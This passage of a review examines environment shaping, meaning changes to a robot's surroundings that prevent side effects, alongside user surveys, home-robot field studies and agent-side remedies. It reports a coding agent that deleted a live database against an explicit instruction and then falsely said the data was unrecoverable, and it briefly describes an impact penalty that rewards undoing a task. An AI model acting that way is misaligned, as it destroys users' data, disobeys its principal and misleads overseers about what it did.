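The two full papers also report different results for the feedback baseline. In the 2021 paper, feedback without a predictive model did no better than doing nothing, because the agent often replaced a disapproved action with one that was just as bad. Adding a predictive model fixed this and reduced the side effects somewhat. The 2022 article reports that feedback with a predictive model could not reduce them, although the grid, the slack and the 500-judgement budget were the same, and it doesn't mention the earlier result. This discrepancy and the 2021 finding that feedback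 sometimes matched shaping for small groups of cars suggest that the size of shaping's advantage depends heavily on details of the baseline.

Environment shaping and feedback differ less in human effort than the figures of five trajectories and 500 judgements suggest. A run between opposite corners of a 15-by-15 room takes at least 28 moves. If the designer watches five runs at the start and five more after each of two trials, they watch 15 runs, or about 420 moves. The designer also has to list the modifications, estimate their costs and predict their effects. But feedback requires a judgement about each action, while someone watching for dirt on a rug can ignore most of a run.

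The experiments show that shaping can remove side effects when the agent's model omits their cause and the task leaves little or no room for detours. They leave open whether shaping or feedback would work better for a robot that knows its location and can take four extra moves.

### What remains untested

The simulated designer performs much better than most users would, because it never misjudges a penalty or makes a mistake when carrying out a modification. Saisubramanian and colleagues acknowledge that people are slow to respond and may give inaccurate feedback or choose a poor modification. The researchers planned to study whether the algorithm picks the same modifications as people would, and to make their methods robust to human error. A useful experiment would give people a room, a robot and limited time, and compare the damage the robot does before and after their changes.

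The lists of modifications were also short. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein tried a second pruning method that groups similar modifications into clusters. It chose about as well as the original method but took longer. They expected clustering to be more useful with larger lists and proposed testing it with more than 100 modifications. Budgeted shaping already fell short with the small list in the road simulation, and without tests on larger lists, it isn't clear how well it would handle a furnished home, where even a few movable objects allow thousands of arrangements.

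The experiments also did not use a physical robot. As of October 2026, there appears to be no published replication of them and no later test of the algorithm. Anand and Saisubramanian cite the shaping paper, but their experiments, in four simulated domains, are about which kind of feedback an agent should ask for and when.

Other researchers have built some of what a more realistic test would need. *Workspace Optimization Techniques to Improve Prediction of Human Motion During Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) describes an algorithm that rearranges real objects in a workspace shared by a person and a robot, and adds virtual obstacles that the person sees through augmented reality. The changes made people's movements easier for the robot to predict. The benefit depended on the task and on how much of the workspace could change, and the researchers left open whether complex arrangements are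 more mentally demanding for people. Both points would matter for shaping in a home, although this study measured predictability, not side effects.

*ERUPT* (2025) presents a toolkit that would suit the trial step of the shaping algorithm. A person wearing an extended-reality headset can grab and move virtual objects, then see the robot's newly planned path before the robot moves. For example, a user could try out a fence and notice that the new route runs past a vase. The toolkit's developers have demonstrated the rearranging and replanning but haven't yet tested whether the toolkit helps people prevent damage.

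## What people say in surveys about side effects and about changing their surroundings

The simulated designer carried out every modification the algorithm picked. Real users may be unwilling to change their surroundings, and the two-party model depends on a designer who will. Saisubramanian and colleagues allow any helper agent to be the designer, but they had a person in mind, and few homes have a second machine that could cover the rug.

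*Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* includes a survey to check two assumptions, that users are willing to shape their environment and that they want fewer side effects even when those effects aren't dangerous. The second assumption matters because a user who doesn't mind a dirty rug has no reason to cover it.

### The 2021 survey

Saisubramanian and Zilberstein recruited 500 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay, and first asked them about their English and their familiarity with AI systems. The researchers then invited 300 of them to take the main survey. They invited only people over 30 because earlier research suggested that this age group is less likely to game such surveys. After discarding incomplete answers and any that took less than a minute, the researchers had 180 valid responses for each of two settings.

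In the first setting, a household robot sprays water on the wall while cleaning the floor. In the second, a self-driving car drives fast through potholes, which makes the ride bumpy, and brakes hard at stop signs, which jerks the passengers. Participants said whether they would tolerate these side effects, rated their tolerance from 1 to 5 (5 being the highest), and said how the side effects would affect their trust.

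The researchers also offered one remedy in each setting. The robot's was a protective sheet on the surface, and the car's was a sensor that detects potholes and limits the car's speed.

| Answer | Household robot | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| Would tolerate the side effect | 76.66% | 87.77% (bumps), 57.22% (hard braking) |
| Mean tolerance score, with 95% confidence interval | 3.06 ± 0.197 | 3.17 ± 0.166 |
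| Tolerance score of 3 or more | 66.11% | 75% |
| Trust unaffected | 52.22% | 50.55% |
| Trust may suffer if the side effects continue | 34.44% | 42.78% |
| Willing to install the remedy | 74.45% | 92.5% |
| Willing to pay for it, among the willing | 64.39% ($10 sheet) | 62.04% ($50 sensor) |
| Willing to pay for it, among everyone | about 48% | about 57% |

The last row, which is not in the paper, is the product of the two rows above it. This assumes that Saisubramanian and Zilberstein calculated the payment percentages out of everyone who was willing to install the remedy.

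### The CHI 2021 study

Saisubramanian, Roberts and Zilberstein also presented a study with 183 participants at CHI 2021, a conference on human-computer interaction. Saisubramanian and colleagues cite it in their 2022 article as evidence that users are generally willing to make minor changes to their environment.

Saisubramanian's February 2021 slides, *Challenges and Directions in Avoiding Negative Side Effects*, describe what appears to be the same study. She recruited 500 people on Mechanical Turk, invited 300 to complete one survey about a Roomba robot vacuum and another about a self-driving car, and got 183 valid responses for each. The side effects were the same three: water on the wall, bumps and hard braking. She doesn't say that the samples overlap, but both papers very probably draw on one group of respondents, with three more responses discarded for the shaping paper, so their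 results shouldn't be counted as independent confirmation of each other.

The household and car results aren't independent either. If only 300 people received invitations and each setting has 180 valid responses, at least 60 people must have answered about both settings.

The slides list four questions and summarize the answers without giving percentages:

1. *Would users tolerate side effects that aren't safety-critical?* Participants chose low, medium or high tolerance. They would generally put up with mild to moderate effects but wanted them kept to a minimum.
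2. *How do side effects affect trust?* Participants could say that they did not trust the system to be capable, that their trust would suffer if it failed to adapt over time, or that their trust was unaffected.
3. *Would users help to reduce the side effects?* They could do so by giving feedback, marking regions where the machine can operate safely, or reconfiguring the environment. Participants were willing to help, and Saisubramanian calls feedback the simplest of these ways to interact with the system.
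4. *Would users accept somewhat worse performance, such as a longer route?* They generally would, especially from the car. Saisubramanian attributes this to the fact that human drivers also take longer routes to avoid bumps.

The third and fourth answers support the rival remedies as much as they support shaping. If a person will give feedback and accept a detour, the robot can learn to go around the rug. In the box-pushing simulations, the robot had no slack, so it could not take any detour that made the delivery longer. If most users would accept a slightly longer delivery, those simulations were stricter than most homes would be. The slides don't give enough detail to tell whether participants preferred one kind of help to another.

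### What tolerance means in the survey and in the model

In the formal model, the designer does nothing if the side-effect penalty is within the tolerance δ_D. Of the 180 people who answered about the household robot, 138 said they would tolerate water on the wall. If "tolerate" meant the same thing in the survey as in the model, roughly three-quarters of users would never start shaping the environment.

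But 134 of the same 180 people were willing to install the sheet. So at least 92 people, just over half the sample, would both tolerate the water and install the sheet. For bumps in the car, the overlap is at least 144 people. Most likely, these participants meant that they would keep using the machine but would prefer a dry wall or a smooth ride. This fits the researchers' own reading that people will tolerate mild side effects but want as few as possible. It also means that we can't use the survey to choose a value for δ_D, or to judge whether the value of 0 in the main simulations is realistic.

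People's scores from 1 to 5 varied widely. Both averages are close to the middle of the scale, and the confidence interval for the household robot, 2.86 to 3.26, includes the midpoint. That interval and the sample size imply a standard deviation of about 1.35, close to the value of about 1.41 expected if everyone had picked a score at random. So people's tolerance for a wet wall is spread over almost the whole scale, and an engineer who designed for the average user would suit few users. This is decent evidence for letting each user decide how bad a side effect is, as the model does.

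People also distinguished between side effects. Far fewer would tolerate hard braking than bumps, even though neither was presented as dangerous.

### Trust

About half of the participants in each setting said that side effects would not affect their trust in the system's abilities. In the household setting, 62 people said that their trust might suffer if nobody reduced the side effects over time, as did 77 in the car setting. The remaining 24 people in the household setting and 12 in the car setting presumably answered that they did not trust the system to be capable. According to Saisubramanian's slides, trust matters because users may abandon a system they no longer trust, even if it outperforms humans.

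Saisubramanian and Zilberstein conclude that reducing side effects is important for trust. The conclusion is plausible, but it doesn't clearly favour shaping. The middle answer in the slides is that trust suffers if "the system does not adapt over time", and a system in a shaped environment doesn't adapt. The robot keeps spraying water in the same places, and the user has adapted by putting up a sheet. A participant who imagined a robot that learns from its mistakes might not think the robot any more competent because a sheet now protects the wall.

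Respondents were also predicting their own future trust. A direct test would measure trust before and after someone makes the change, and compare it with trust in a robot that has learned to avoid the damage by itself.

### Would people really put down the sheet?

The household figure is the most relevant result for environment shaping. Of 180 people, 134 were willing to install the sheet, and sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 68% to 81% for that share. About 86 people would install the sheet and pay $10 for it, about 48 would install it only if they didn't have to buy it, and 46 wouldn't install it at all. A manufacturer who wanted most customers to use the sheet would do well to include it with the robot.

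Some of the numbers contain small errors. The 92.5% for the car can't be right, because 92.5% of 180 people is 166.5. The intended number was probably 166 people, or 92.2%, since 103 out of 166 is almost exactly the 62.04% who would pay for the sensor. The paper's payment figure for the sheet, 64.39%, can't be right either, because 86 out of 134 is 64.18% and 87 is 64.93%. These errors change the results by less than one percentage point.

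A bigger problem is that the questions were hypothetical. Nobody had to install a sheet or spend $10. Support fell from 74% to 48% when the sheet had a price, which suggests that even a small cost reduces support. Installing a sheet would also take time and effort, which participants had little reason to think hard about while filling in a form.

Hypothetical answers can also understate willingness. *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (2026) reports a survey on imagined uses of chatbots and of robots that either act autonomously or have a remote human operator. The researchers note that someone who wouldn't seek out a service may have little personal need for it. Some of the 46 people who refused the sheet may likewise not have needed it because they had tiled walls. Still, overstatement seems the more likely error here, because people could say yes without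 having to do anything, and saying yes sounded helpful.

The sheet is also close to the easiest modification to accept, since it is cheap, the user can remove it, and nothing else in the room has to move. Getting rid of a favourite rug or living with a fence across the room is a much bigger imposition, and the survey has no data on either. We can't assume that the 74% acceptance rate for the sheet applies to every item on a designer's list.

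Participants also did not agree to do the rest of the designer's job. In the shaping algorithm, the designer watches sample runs, estimates the penalty, compares modifications, tries one and updates the map, possibly several times. In the survey, the researchers had already identified the side effect and chosen the remedy. This is more like a manufacturer telling customers to put a sheet by the skirting board, which customers can do without the algorithm. The survey gives reasonable support to shaping as advice for users to follow, but much less to having users search for modifications themselves.

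### The pothole sensor

In the survey, 92.5% of respondents said they would install the pothole sensor. The sensor changes the car (the agent) and leaves the potholes in place, so this result doesn't show that people are willing to change their surroundings.

If anything, the car results suggest that people prefer changing the agent, but they are only weak evidence. More people accepted the sensor than the sheet, and more of the whole sample would pay for it, although it cost five times as much. But a bumpy ride affects the passenger's own body, and $50 may seem trivial next to the price of a car, which costs far more than a household robot. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein describe people as willing to pay when the remedy is affordable relative to the cost of the system. To find out whether people prefer changing the agent or the environment, researchers would have to offer both remedies for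 the same side effect.

Another problem with the car question is that it concerns passengers, while the designer in the driving simulations is the road authority. Passengers' willingness doesn't show what an authority would do. It would have been closer to the simulations to ask whether drivers would accept a lower speed limit on a damaged road, or pay towards repairing it.

Finally, the pothole sensor addresses the milder of the car's two side effects, the bumps, which nearly 88% of participants would tolerate. Hard braking at stop signs bothered many more people, and the sensor does not reduce it.

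Without the car, the published percentages on willingness to change one's surroundings come down to a single question about a single sheet.

### Later surveys on control and effort

No later survey appears to repeat this question. Researchers have since asked people how much control they want over home robots and how much effort they expect the robots to take, but those questions are less directly related to shaping.

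Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, asked 21 people to imagine using the same household robot in four versions:

- One is fully autonomous and can start chores without being told to.
- One learns chores from the user's demonstrations and then does them by itself.
- One has a professional operating it remotely.
- One is under the user's own remote control.

Participants rated each version on six statements about their "sense of agency", meaning how much they would feel in control of what happens. A statistical model fitted to the ratings predicts 3.4 out of 5 for the robot the user controls, 2.5 for the one the user has taught, and 1.5 for the fully autonomous one. Involving a third party, whether a manufacturer or an operator, lowered the ratings more than autonomy did.

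Participants then ranked the four robots for eight household tasks. The researchers left two of the tasks out of their analysis, partly because participants had found them confusing. Participants saw watering plants and fetching the mail as low-risk, so they wanted little involvement and mostly preferred the autonomous robot or the one they had taught. For preparing a snack for a child with allergies or fetching medication, they overwhelmingly wanted to control the robot themselves and ranked the fully autonomous one last.

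Environment shaping is meant for side effects that aren't safety-critical, so it requires the user's involvement in the kind of task where these participants wanted to be involved least. That is a problem if shaping takes repeated effort, but less of one if the user does a little work at the start and can then forget about it. The taught robot also works this way, and one participant liked it for fetching the mail because "[I] can teach it and test it, and also correct it remotely". Shaping gives the user a different sort of control, since the user decides what happens to the rug while the manufacturer's program continues to run the robot. The study did not include that option, so its results don't show whether people would find it satisfying.

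The paper also found that some participants ranked the user-controlled robot lower because they doubted that they could control it well. The shaping model assumes that designers carry out every modification correctly, so it doesn't account for people who might not try to rearrange a room for a robot because they have similar doubts.

Yang and colleagues caution that their sample may not represent the general public. The researchers recruited 21 people at an American university, all between 18 and 34 years old, and 18 of them were women. The participants judged the robots from a video and written descriptions, without using a robot themselves.

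The older adults in *Robotic support for older adults with cognitive and mobility impairments* tried a robot and gave it an average of 5.33 out of 7 for ease of use, their highest rating on the questionnaire. Ease of use was defined as the belief that using the robot will be free of effort. This covers the effort of operating the robot, not of preparing a home for it, and a robot that seems easy to use could seem much less so if people had to move furniture for it.

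In the interviews for *User Acceptance of a Home Robotic Assistant for Individuals With Physical Disabilities*, participants said they would still have the robot at home after it had dropped an object or run a noisy fan. This agrees with the tolerance people reported in 2021, with the advantage that these participants had seen the mistakes happen. But three of them would accept the robot only if it corrected its own mistakes. Some people who need a robot because of a disability would also find it hard to lay a sheet or lift a rug, so the designer would have to be a relative or carer. The interviews did not cover whether relatives or carers would be willing to do this.

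A 2025 review of research on assistive robots, *Independent Living for Older Adults with Cognitive Impairment*, reports a similar expectation. Its recommendations include customizing a robot's functions to the household, partly to give users a greater sense of control, and adapting its navigation to the layout of the home. Unlike environment shaping, both would adapt the robot rather than the home.

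People who already own a robot may be more willing to change their surroundings. Engadget's *Study finds Roomba owners heart their vacuums, accept flaws* (2007) describes research at Georgia Tech in which some owners were willing to buy new rugs, clean the floor before the robot did, and choose refrigerators with more clearance underneath. These changes go well beyond a $10 sheet, but they help the robot do its job, so they don't show that the same owners would work to prevent side effects.

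A better survey about shaping could borrow a method from *Astro, I'm Home!* (Fischer et al., 2026). The researchers put an Astro robot in a home for two months, identified what made it hard to use, and filmed those difficulties. They then showed the video, which lasts under three minutes, to people on Mechanical Turk and measured how usable and trustworthy the robot seemed to them. A survey about shaping could show a robot wetting a wall, then a person listing remedies, trying them and updating the map, and ask viewers how much of that work they would do themselves.

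## What homes, warehouses, roads and software systems have changed in practice

The survey about the protective sheet recorded what people said they would do, while field studies of robot vacuum cleaners and lawnmowers show what owners have actually done to their homes and gardens, sometimes with considerable effort. Owners made most of these changes to help the robot do its job, and only a few to stop it from damaging something. The best-known changes to warehouses and roads were also meant to improve performance.

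### The field studies

In 2006, Forlizzi and DiSalvo published an early study of American households that tried out a Roomba. According to *Domestic Robots and the Dream of Automation* (Schneiders, Kanstrup and colleagues, 2021), one finding was that people needed to adapt the home so that the robot could work well. For *My Roomba Is Rambo* (2007), Sung, Guo and colleagues interviewed enthusiastic owners they found through an online forum. This is probably the Georgia Tech research that Engadget reported.

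*Domestic Robot Ecology* (Sung, Grinter and Christensen, 2010) describes a later, longer study by the same university of people who had never owned a robotic appliance. According to *Robots in the Wild*, the fieldwork ran from June 2007 to August 2008 and involved 149 home visits. *Living with a Vacuum Cleaning Robot* (Fink, Bauwens and colleagues, 2013) used a similar method in Switzerland.

| Study | Households | Source of the robot | Time with the robot |
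|---|---|---|---|
| Sung and colleagues (2007) | 30 in four countries | Already owned | One week to five years |
| Sung, Grinter and Christensen | 30 around Atlanta | Gift from the researchers | Six months |
| Fink and colleagues | 9 around Lausanne | Provided free | Six months |
| Schneiders and colleagues | 24 in Denmark | 21 already owned one, 3 borrowed one | Two weeks to ten years for owners, ten days for borrowers |

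### Changes that helped the robot

Of the 30 enthusiasts' households, 27 had changed something for the Roomba. They lifted wires off the floor, moved furniture and raised chairs so that the robot could pass underneath. Some prepared their homes before it arrived. One person taped down a carpet's tassels before every run.

One woman threw away her living-room rug because its long pile kept catching in the robot's brushes. She removed it to help the robot work, whereas the user in the box-pushing example might remove a rug to keep it clean.

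Sung and colleagues chose people who were unusually attached to their robots, so the 90% figure can't be generalized to all owners. But the Danish households made equally large changes. Several removed the thresholds between rooms, and others fixed furniture to the wall or bought longer legs for a couch. All 13 households with a robotic lawnmower had altered their gardens, for example by sinking a trampoline into the ground, removing flower beds, replacing grass with tiles, or putting up a fence to keep the mower from falling into a lake.

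The residents spent money or effort on these changes and expected to save time in return, a benefit that protecting a rug does not offer.

In Switzerland, the robot sometimes prompted changes that people already wanted. One family bought covers for the cables of its television and games console, which the mother said had annoyed her for a long time. A 71-year-old woman felt sorry for the robot when it bumped into magazines that had stood in her living room for more than two years, so she cleared them away. Such changes are easy to accept because they would improve the home even without a robot.

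### Permanent changes and repeated chores

Some changes, such as removing a threshold or covering cables, need to be made only once. Fink and colleagues observed most adjustments in the first two weeks. In the three households that kept using the robot regularly, people settled into a routine after about two months and stopped making new changes.

Other changes last only as long as someone keeps making them. Throughout a six-month study, one man in Switzerland who lived alone put his coffee table on the sofa and moved the chairs out of the way whenever he ran the robot. Children in other households built walls out of furniture and other objects to keep the robot in or out of an area, but soon lost interest.

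The shaping model handles the first kind of change better. It spreads the cost C of a modification over n runs, which makes sense for a sheet that stays on the floor, but moving chairs takes the same effort every time. At an illustrative cost of 0.1 per run, the total reaches 2.4 after 24 runs, which equals the cost of covering the whole rug in the earlier example, and it keeps rising. A designer who divides the cost of such a chore by the number of runs will greatly underestimate it.

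Robots also tend to run more often than people vacuum. Some Danish households went from cleaning once a week to cleaning every day, so they had to clear the floor more often. But none of the participants in Schneiders and colleagues' study regretted switching to a robot. They found preparing the floor and maintaining the robot more agreeable than vacuuming or mowing. However, the researchers recruited some of them from Facebook groups for robot owners, where people who have given up on their robots are probably rare.

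### What people would not change

Fink and colleagues conclude that the Swiss households generally didn't like adjusting their homes for the robot. The researchers observed many adjustments, but most were small, such as picking up toys or moving a cable. People were more reluctant to give up a carpet that caused trouble, and some refused.

They also cared about how a room looked. Some didn't want the charging station in the living room, and one woman kept the robot out of her painting room because it disturbed the mood. A model based only on the effort of making a change would leave out this objection, because a charging station is no harder to put in a living room than in a hallway.

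Adjustments seemed easier for people who lived alone. When several people share a home, they must all agree to remove a carpet, and Fink and colleagues note that reaching agreement takes effort. The shaping model has a single designer with one set of penalties and costs, but family members may disagree about how bad a stain is or how much the rug matters, and the work of moving it may fall to someone else.

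Some Danish owners were also unwilling or unable to change their homes. One man's robot could get into the bathroom but not out again, so he closed the door before each run. Others carried the robot past an obstacle or cleaned the remaining areas by hand. These compromises are reasonable when a permanent change is too much trouble, but they leave people with some of the work the robot was supposed to do.

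Six months after receiving a Roomba, only three of the nine Swiss households used it regularly and two had stopped completely, even though the researchers had recruited only people with some interest in having one. A permanent change to the home would not have been worthwhile for most of these households, which is a reason to start with changes that are easy to undo.

### Changes that prevented damage

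The closest match to environment shaping in these studies comes from a Danish household that made special feet for its loudspeakers so that the cleaning robot wouldn't scratch them. The scratches were a side effect of the cleaning, and the owners prevented them without altering the robot. The feet are also a small change that is easy to reverse. The household presumably made them after noticing the problem, as environment shaping intends.

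The 71-year-old woman who cleared away her magazines was also afraid that the Roomba would leave marks on her Persian carpets, a problem much like the rug example. She used the robot only in the kitchen, which had no Persian carpet, rather than covering or removing the carpets. This protected them, but she gave up most of the cleaning the robot could have done. A protective sheet would have made little sense, because the robot was supposed to clean the surface underneath. A cover better suits a robot that only crosses a carpet.

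Tidying up can both prevent damage and help the robot. In one Danish garden, somebody forgot to clear the lawn before mowing, and the mower destroyed a towel and then broke down. Picking up the towel would have prevented both. This makes it hard to classify the purpose of such a chore, and people may do it to help the robot without thinking much about what the robot might damage.

Vaussard and colleagues (2014) combined the Swiss interviews with laboratory tests of seven robot vacuums. Six of the nine households were afraid to let the robot clean while they were out, partly because they didn't trust it around fragile objects on the floor. In the laboratory, the researchers put an accelerometer inside a weighted dustbin and counted how many times per hour each robot hit it. The robot with the fewest impacts slowed down as it approached an obstacle, while others kept their speed until they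 touched it. Buying a gentler robot is an agent-side fix, and for somebody with many fragile things it could be less work than moving them all.

The same research found that charging stations used electricity even when the robot was fully charged. With the robot connected, they drew between 3.2 and 8.1 watts, depending on the model, or roughly 28 to 71 kilowatt-hours over a year. Most of the households switched the robot off and unplugged its station between runs, which saved electricity but prevented programmable robots from starting at their scheduled time. If the socket counts as part of the surroundings, this change reduced a side effect but also stopped the robot from doing its task unaided.

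### Warehouses and roads

Saisubramanian and colleagues introduce environment shaping with examples from industry. Amazon improved its warehouse robots' performance by optimizing the layout of the buildings, covering skylights to reduce glare, and repositioning air conditioning units to blow out to the side. They also cite proposals to make self-driving cars more reliable by putting barcodes on traffic signs and redesigning roads.

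All of these changes help machines do their assigned tasks, as Saisubramanian and colleagues acknowledge. The changes show that an organization can sometimes improve a machine's performance more by altering a building than by altering the machine, but they aren't evidence that it would alter the building to prevent a side effect that doesn't harm the organization itself.

Amazon is in an unusually good position to make such changes because it runs both the robots and the warehouses. It pays for an improvement and also benefits from it, so it has reason to keep the new layout for as long as the robots work better with it. A household is in a similar position on a smaller scale, although its members may disagree about the changes.

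On public roads, the costs and benefits of changing the surroundings fall on different parties. In 2020, Michigan announced plans for a corridor of about 40 miles between Detroit and Ann Arbor for connected and automated vehicles. A pilot on three miles of Interstate 94 followed in 2024, with roadside sensors that can pass traffic information to equipped vehicles. The pilot's short length suggests that shared infrastructure changes much more slowly than a living room. A road also has to keep working for drivers whose cars can't use the new equipment, which limits how far an authority can adapt it to machines.

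### A coding agent and a live database

A software agent's surroundings are the files, databases and permissions it works with. In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with the coding agent of Replit, an online programming platform. The agent deleted the production database, which held the application's live records, although Lemkin had told it to make no more changes. It also told him, wrongly, that he could not restore the data.

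Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote on X that the deletion was unacceptable and should never be possible. He said the company had begun automatically separating development databases from production databases. An agent would then use a development copy, so a mistaken deletion there would leave the live records intact.

The incident fits the definition of a negative side effect poorly. The definition covers effects that the agent's model leaves out, but Lemkin had explicitly forbidden changes. The database was also part of what the agent was supposed to be building, so deleting it was closer to failing at the task. And losing a company's live data can be much more serious than the tolerable damage that environment shaping is meant to reduce.

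Replit's remedy fits better because it works much like the sheet over the rug: the agent can issue the same command as before, but the command no longer harms anything valuable. If the agent has no access to the production database, this holds whatever policy it follows, which is the idea behind robust shaping. Lemkin had instead tried to change the agent's behaviour with an instruction, which failed.

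In the shaping model, the designer is normally the user. Here, the company that built the agent also changed its surroundings, so one change to the platform can protect every customer. Programmers were separating test data from live data long before they had AI agents, because people also delete databases by mistake.

The separation can't remove all the risk. Releasing a new version of an application may involve changing the structure of the production database, and an agent that is allowed to do this can still destroy live data. The user would need further protection at that step, such as a backup or a rule that a person must approve the change.

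### Which reported side effects had an environmental remedy

Oregon State University's *Negative Side Effects* repository collects side effects of deployed AI systems from news articles and research papers. Each entry describes the setting and side effect and gives the place and date. It is meant to help researchers move beyond simple grid worlds, such as the two in which Saisubramanian and colleagues tested shaping.

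To judge whether shaping could have helped in a real incident, we also need to know who controlled the surroundings and whether a change would have left the task possible. The survey that accompanies the repository includes three cases, mentioned earlier, that give different answers:

- **The vacuum cleaner in South Korea.** The woman whose hair it sucked in could have closed the bedroom door while it was running. This would have cost nothing and left the rest of the home accessible. But she had little reason to do so before she knew about the danger, and a first accident of this kind is bad enough that waiting for it is a poor strategy.
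- **The car that splashes pedestrians.** A road authority could improve the drainage so that puddles don't form. The passenger can't do this, and the pedestrian can't either. Slowing the car down may be cheaper if puddles are rare.
- **The cars in Boston that stopped for seagulls.** Nobody can keep birds off every road. The engineers' solution, teaching the car to edge forward, was clearly better.

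A raised bed might also have protected the woman in South Korea, but changing how she slept to accommodate a vacuum cleaner would have been a much greater imposition than closing a door.

### Enveloping, and who adapts to whom

The philosopher Luciano Floridi calls the adaptation of surroundings to machines "enveloping". In industrial robotics, a robot's envelope is the three-dimensional space it can work in. In *The Fourth Revolution* (2014), Floridi gives the example of a dishwasher. Engineers built a box in which a simple mechanism can wash dishes well, instead of a robot that stands at the sink and washes them as a person does. Floridi argues that we increasingly adapt whole homes, offices and cities to machines in the same way, and that this explains much of what machines can now do.

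Floridi worries that people may end up adapting to their machines. He compares the relationship to a marriage in which one partner is stubborn and does more and more of the housework, while the other is flexible but increasingly lazy and dependent. The stubborn partner comes to shape the couple's life without intending to.

The household studies partly support this worry. A Danish couple who borrowed a robot for ten days began to check apartments for thresholds and small corners, and signed a lease for one that suited a robot. Another participant had designed a house with a robot in mind. Schneiders and colleagues also discuss Verne, a researcher who documented life with her own robotic lawnmower. The mower reduced her manual gardening but added engineering and electrical work, and adapting the garden to it changed the layout in ways she hadn't anticipated.

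Owners' attachment to the machine can add to the pressure to tidy. Some of the enthusiasts in Sung and colleagues' study said tidying up for the Roomba was the least they could do, given how hard it worked, and the researchers noticed something close to guilt in this.

Environment shaping can reasonably be defended on the grounds that the user decides which modifications are available and can refuse all of them. If the changes are small and reversible, the user can also undo them later, for example by picking up a sheet they laid down. The purpose of a change matters too. Protecting a loudspeaker from scratches makes the robot fit in with what the user values, while throwing away a rug for the robot's sake does the reverse.

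The reply is weaker for changes that are hard to undo, such as tiling a lawn or removing a threshold. It also depends on treating "the user" as one person. In 17 of the 20 Danish households with more than one member, a single person was responsible for the robot. The others have to live with the changes that person chooses, and may not have agreed to them.

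## When to change the environment and when to change the agent

Shaping the environment, for example by covering a rug, makes sense only if it works better than an agent-side fix, meaning a change to the agent's model, reward, constraints or policy. The case for shaping depends on six premises about what agents can't do, what users can do, and the task and surroundings. None of them always holds, so the better remedy varies from case to case.

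### Three ways to change the agent

An agent that learns from feedback predicts the penalty of each action and then plans again, putting its task first. Let Q(s, a) be the value, for the task, of taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. The agent keeps only the actions for which

max Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a) ≤ (1 − γ)δ

where the maximum is over all actions a′, γ is the discount factor and δ is the slack. From these actions, it builds the policy with the lowest predicted penalty. Saisubramanian and colleagues set γ to 0.95, so a single choice can use up at most a twentieth of the slack. This keeps the total loss within δ, but it can also rule out an acceptable detour whose whole cost comes from one turning. The user's effort is another drawback. According to *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (2025), a survey, judgements on individual steps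 give an agent a more precise signal than one overall rating, but they may also burden the user more.

A more cautious agent asks which features of the world it may change. In a method that Zhang, Durfee and Singh published in 2018, the agent treats every feature it is unsure about as locked and looks for a plan that changes none of them. If it finds one, it doesn't need to ask. Otherwise it asks the user about a few features and plans again. This can prevent damage before it happens, whereas feedback and shaping usually begin after some damage is done. But the agent can ask only about features in its model, and in a 2020 version it stops work if it finds that the side effects are unavoidable. It also has to recognize when it needs to ask. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) compared several ways of training small language-model agents on examples of what not to do. None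 of them taught the agents to ask when it was unclear in new tasks which contact the user meant.

Impact penalties do without a person's judgement of each side effect. The designer of the agent subtracts a general measure of disturbance from its reward, which Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, write as

R(s) = R_spec(s) − λ · d(s, b)

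R_spec is the reward for the task, b is a baseline state such as the one that would exist if the agent had done nothing, d measures how far the present state s is from that baseline, and λ sets how heavily that distance is penalized. The baseline is hard to choose. Suppose an agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls. If b is the world without the agent, the agent has an incentive to put the vase back on the belt after collecting the reward. Engineers can prevent this by comparing each action with doing nothing from that moment on, but then an agent that opens the front door has no incentive to close it before the wind knocks something over. Doing nothing can also be dangerous, for example when the agent is driving a car. Because d measures the size of a change, the penalty may also discourage harmless and even useful changes.

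### The 2022 comparison

Saisubramanian and colleagues compare shaping with feedback in a table, which reads as follows in plainer words:

| | Learning from feedback | Environment shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's state representation | Must be rich enough to learn about the side effect | No requirement |
| Change to the agent's model | Add a penalty for side effects | None |
| Help from the person | Immediate feedback | Rearranging the environment |
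| What affects performance | Biases in how the agent collects feedback | How well the designer predicts the agent's policy from sample runs |
| Environment | No requirement | The user can change it, and a file describes it |
| Unavoidable side effects | Cannot eliminate them | Can eliminate them |

The last row applies only if the user has a suitable modification available. The table also omits the number of homes affected, the other people in them and the expense, and these factors often determine which remedy is better.

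### No policy can remove an unavoidable side effect

When a rug covers the whole floor, keeping the rug clean requires changing the surroundings, giving up the task or giving the agent new abilities.

The weak point in this argument is that its premise rules out only changes to the agent's policy, and engineers could also give the agent new abilities. For example, a robot that could lift the box would leave the carpet clean. A robot might also repair the damage afterwards. Saisubramanian and colleagues note in their survey that repainting can reverse marks on a wall, although the agent may need outside help to do it, and they suggest that one agent could undo the side effects of another.

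The narrower version is usually enough for the user, though. Few people would buy their robot a lifting arm to protect a carpet when they could lay a sheet over the carpet. When some damage is unavoidable, feedback can still reduce it by steering the robot towards surfaces it harms less, but if the user wants no damage, shaping is usually the only practical option. It is unclear how often users face this situation, because the simulated rooms with unavoidable side effects were deliberately designed to have them.

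### The agent may lack the features to learn

A robot that learns only from whether it is pushing a box can't tell a rug from bare floor, so it gets contradictory feedback on the same action, and more feedback won't resolve the contradiction. The feedback method of Saisubramanian and colleagues also needs a separate penalty for each action, so it can't handle damage that depends on a whole run and can't be divided among individual actions. Covering the rug with a protective sheet works in both cases.

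This premise was easier to defend in 2021. Many recent robots use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. If a rug is in the picture, the model receives information about it even though no engineer listed "rug" as a feature.

*Beyond Behaviour* (2026) tested whether such models also register that harm is approaching, and reports results for three of them. It used 1,200 videos from one collection and 306 from *HomeSafe-Bench* (2026), a test of whether AI models can spot dangerous actions by household robots. In each video, a hazard develops into visible harm. As the harm drew nearer, the models' internal states in the parts that process images and language became less like their states in calm scenes. But controlling for moving objects and changes in appearance reduced this difference to about a third of its original size. Most of the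 reaction was therefore probably to movement and visual change, although one model's language states remained unusual after these controls.

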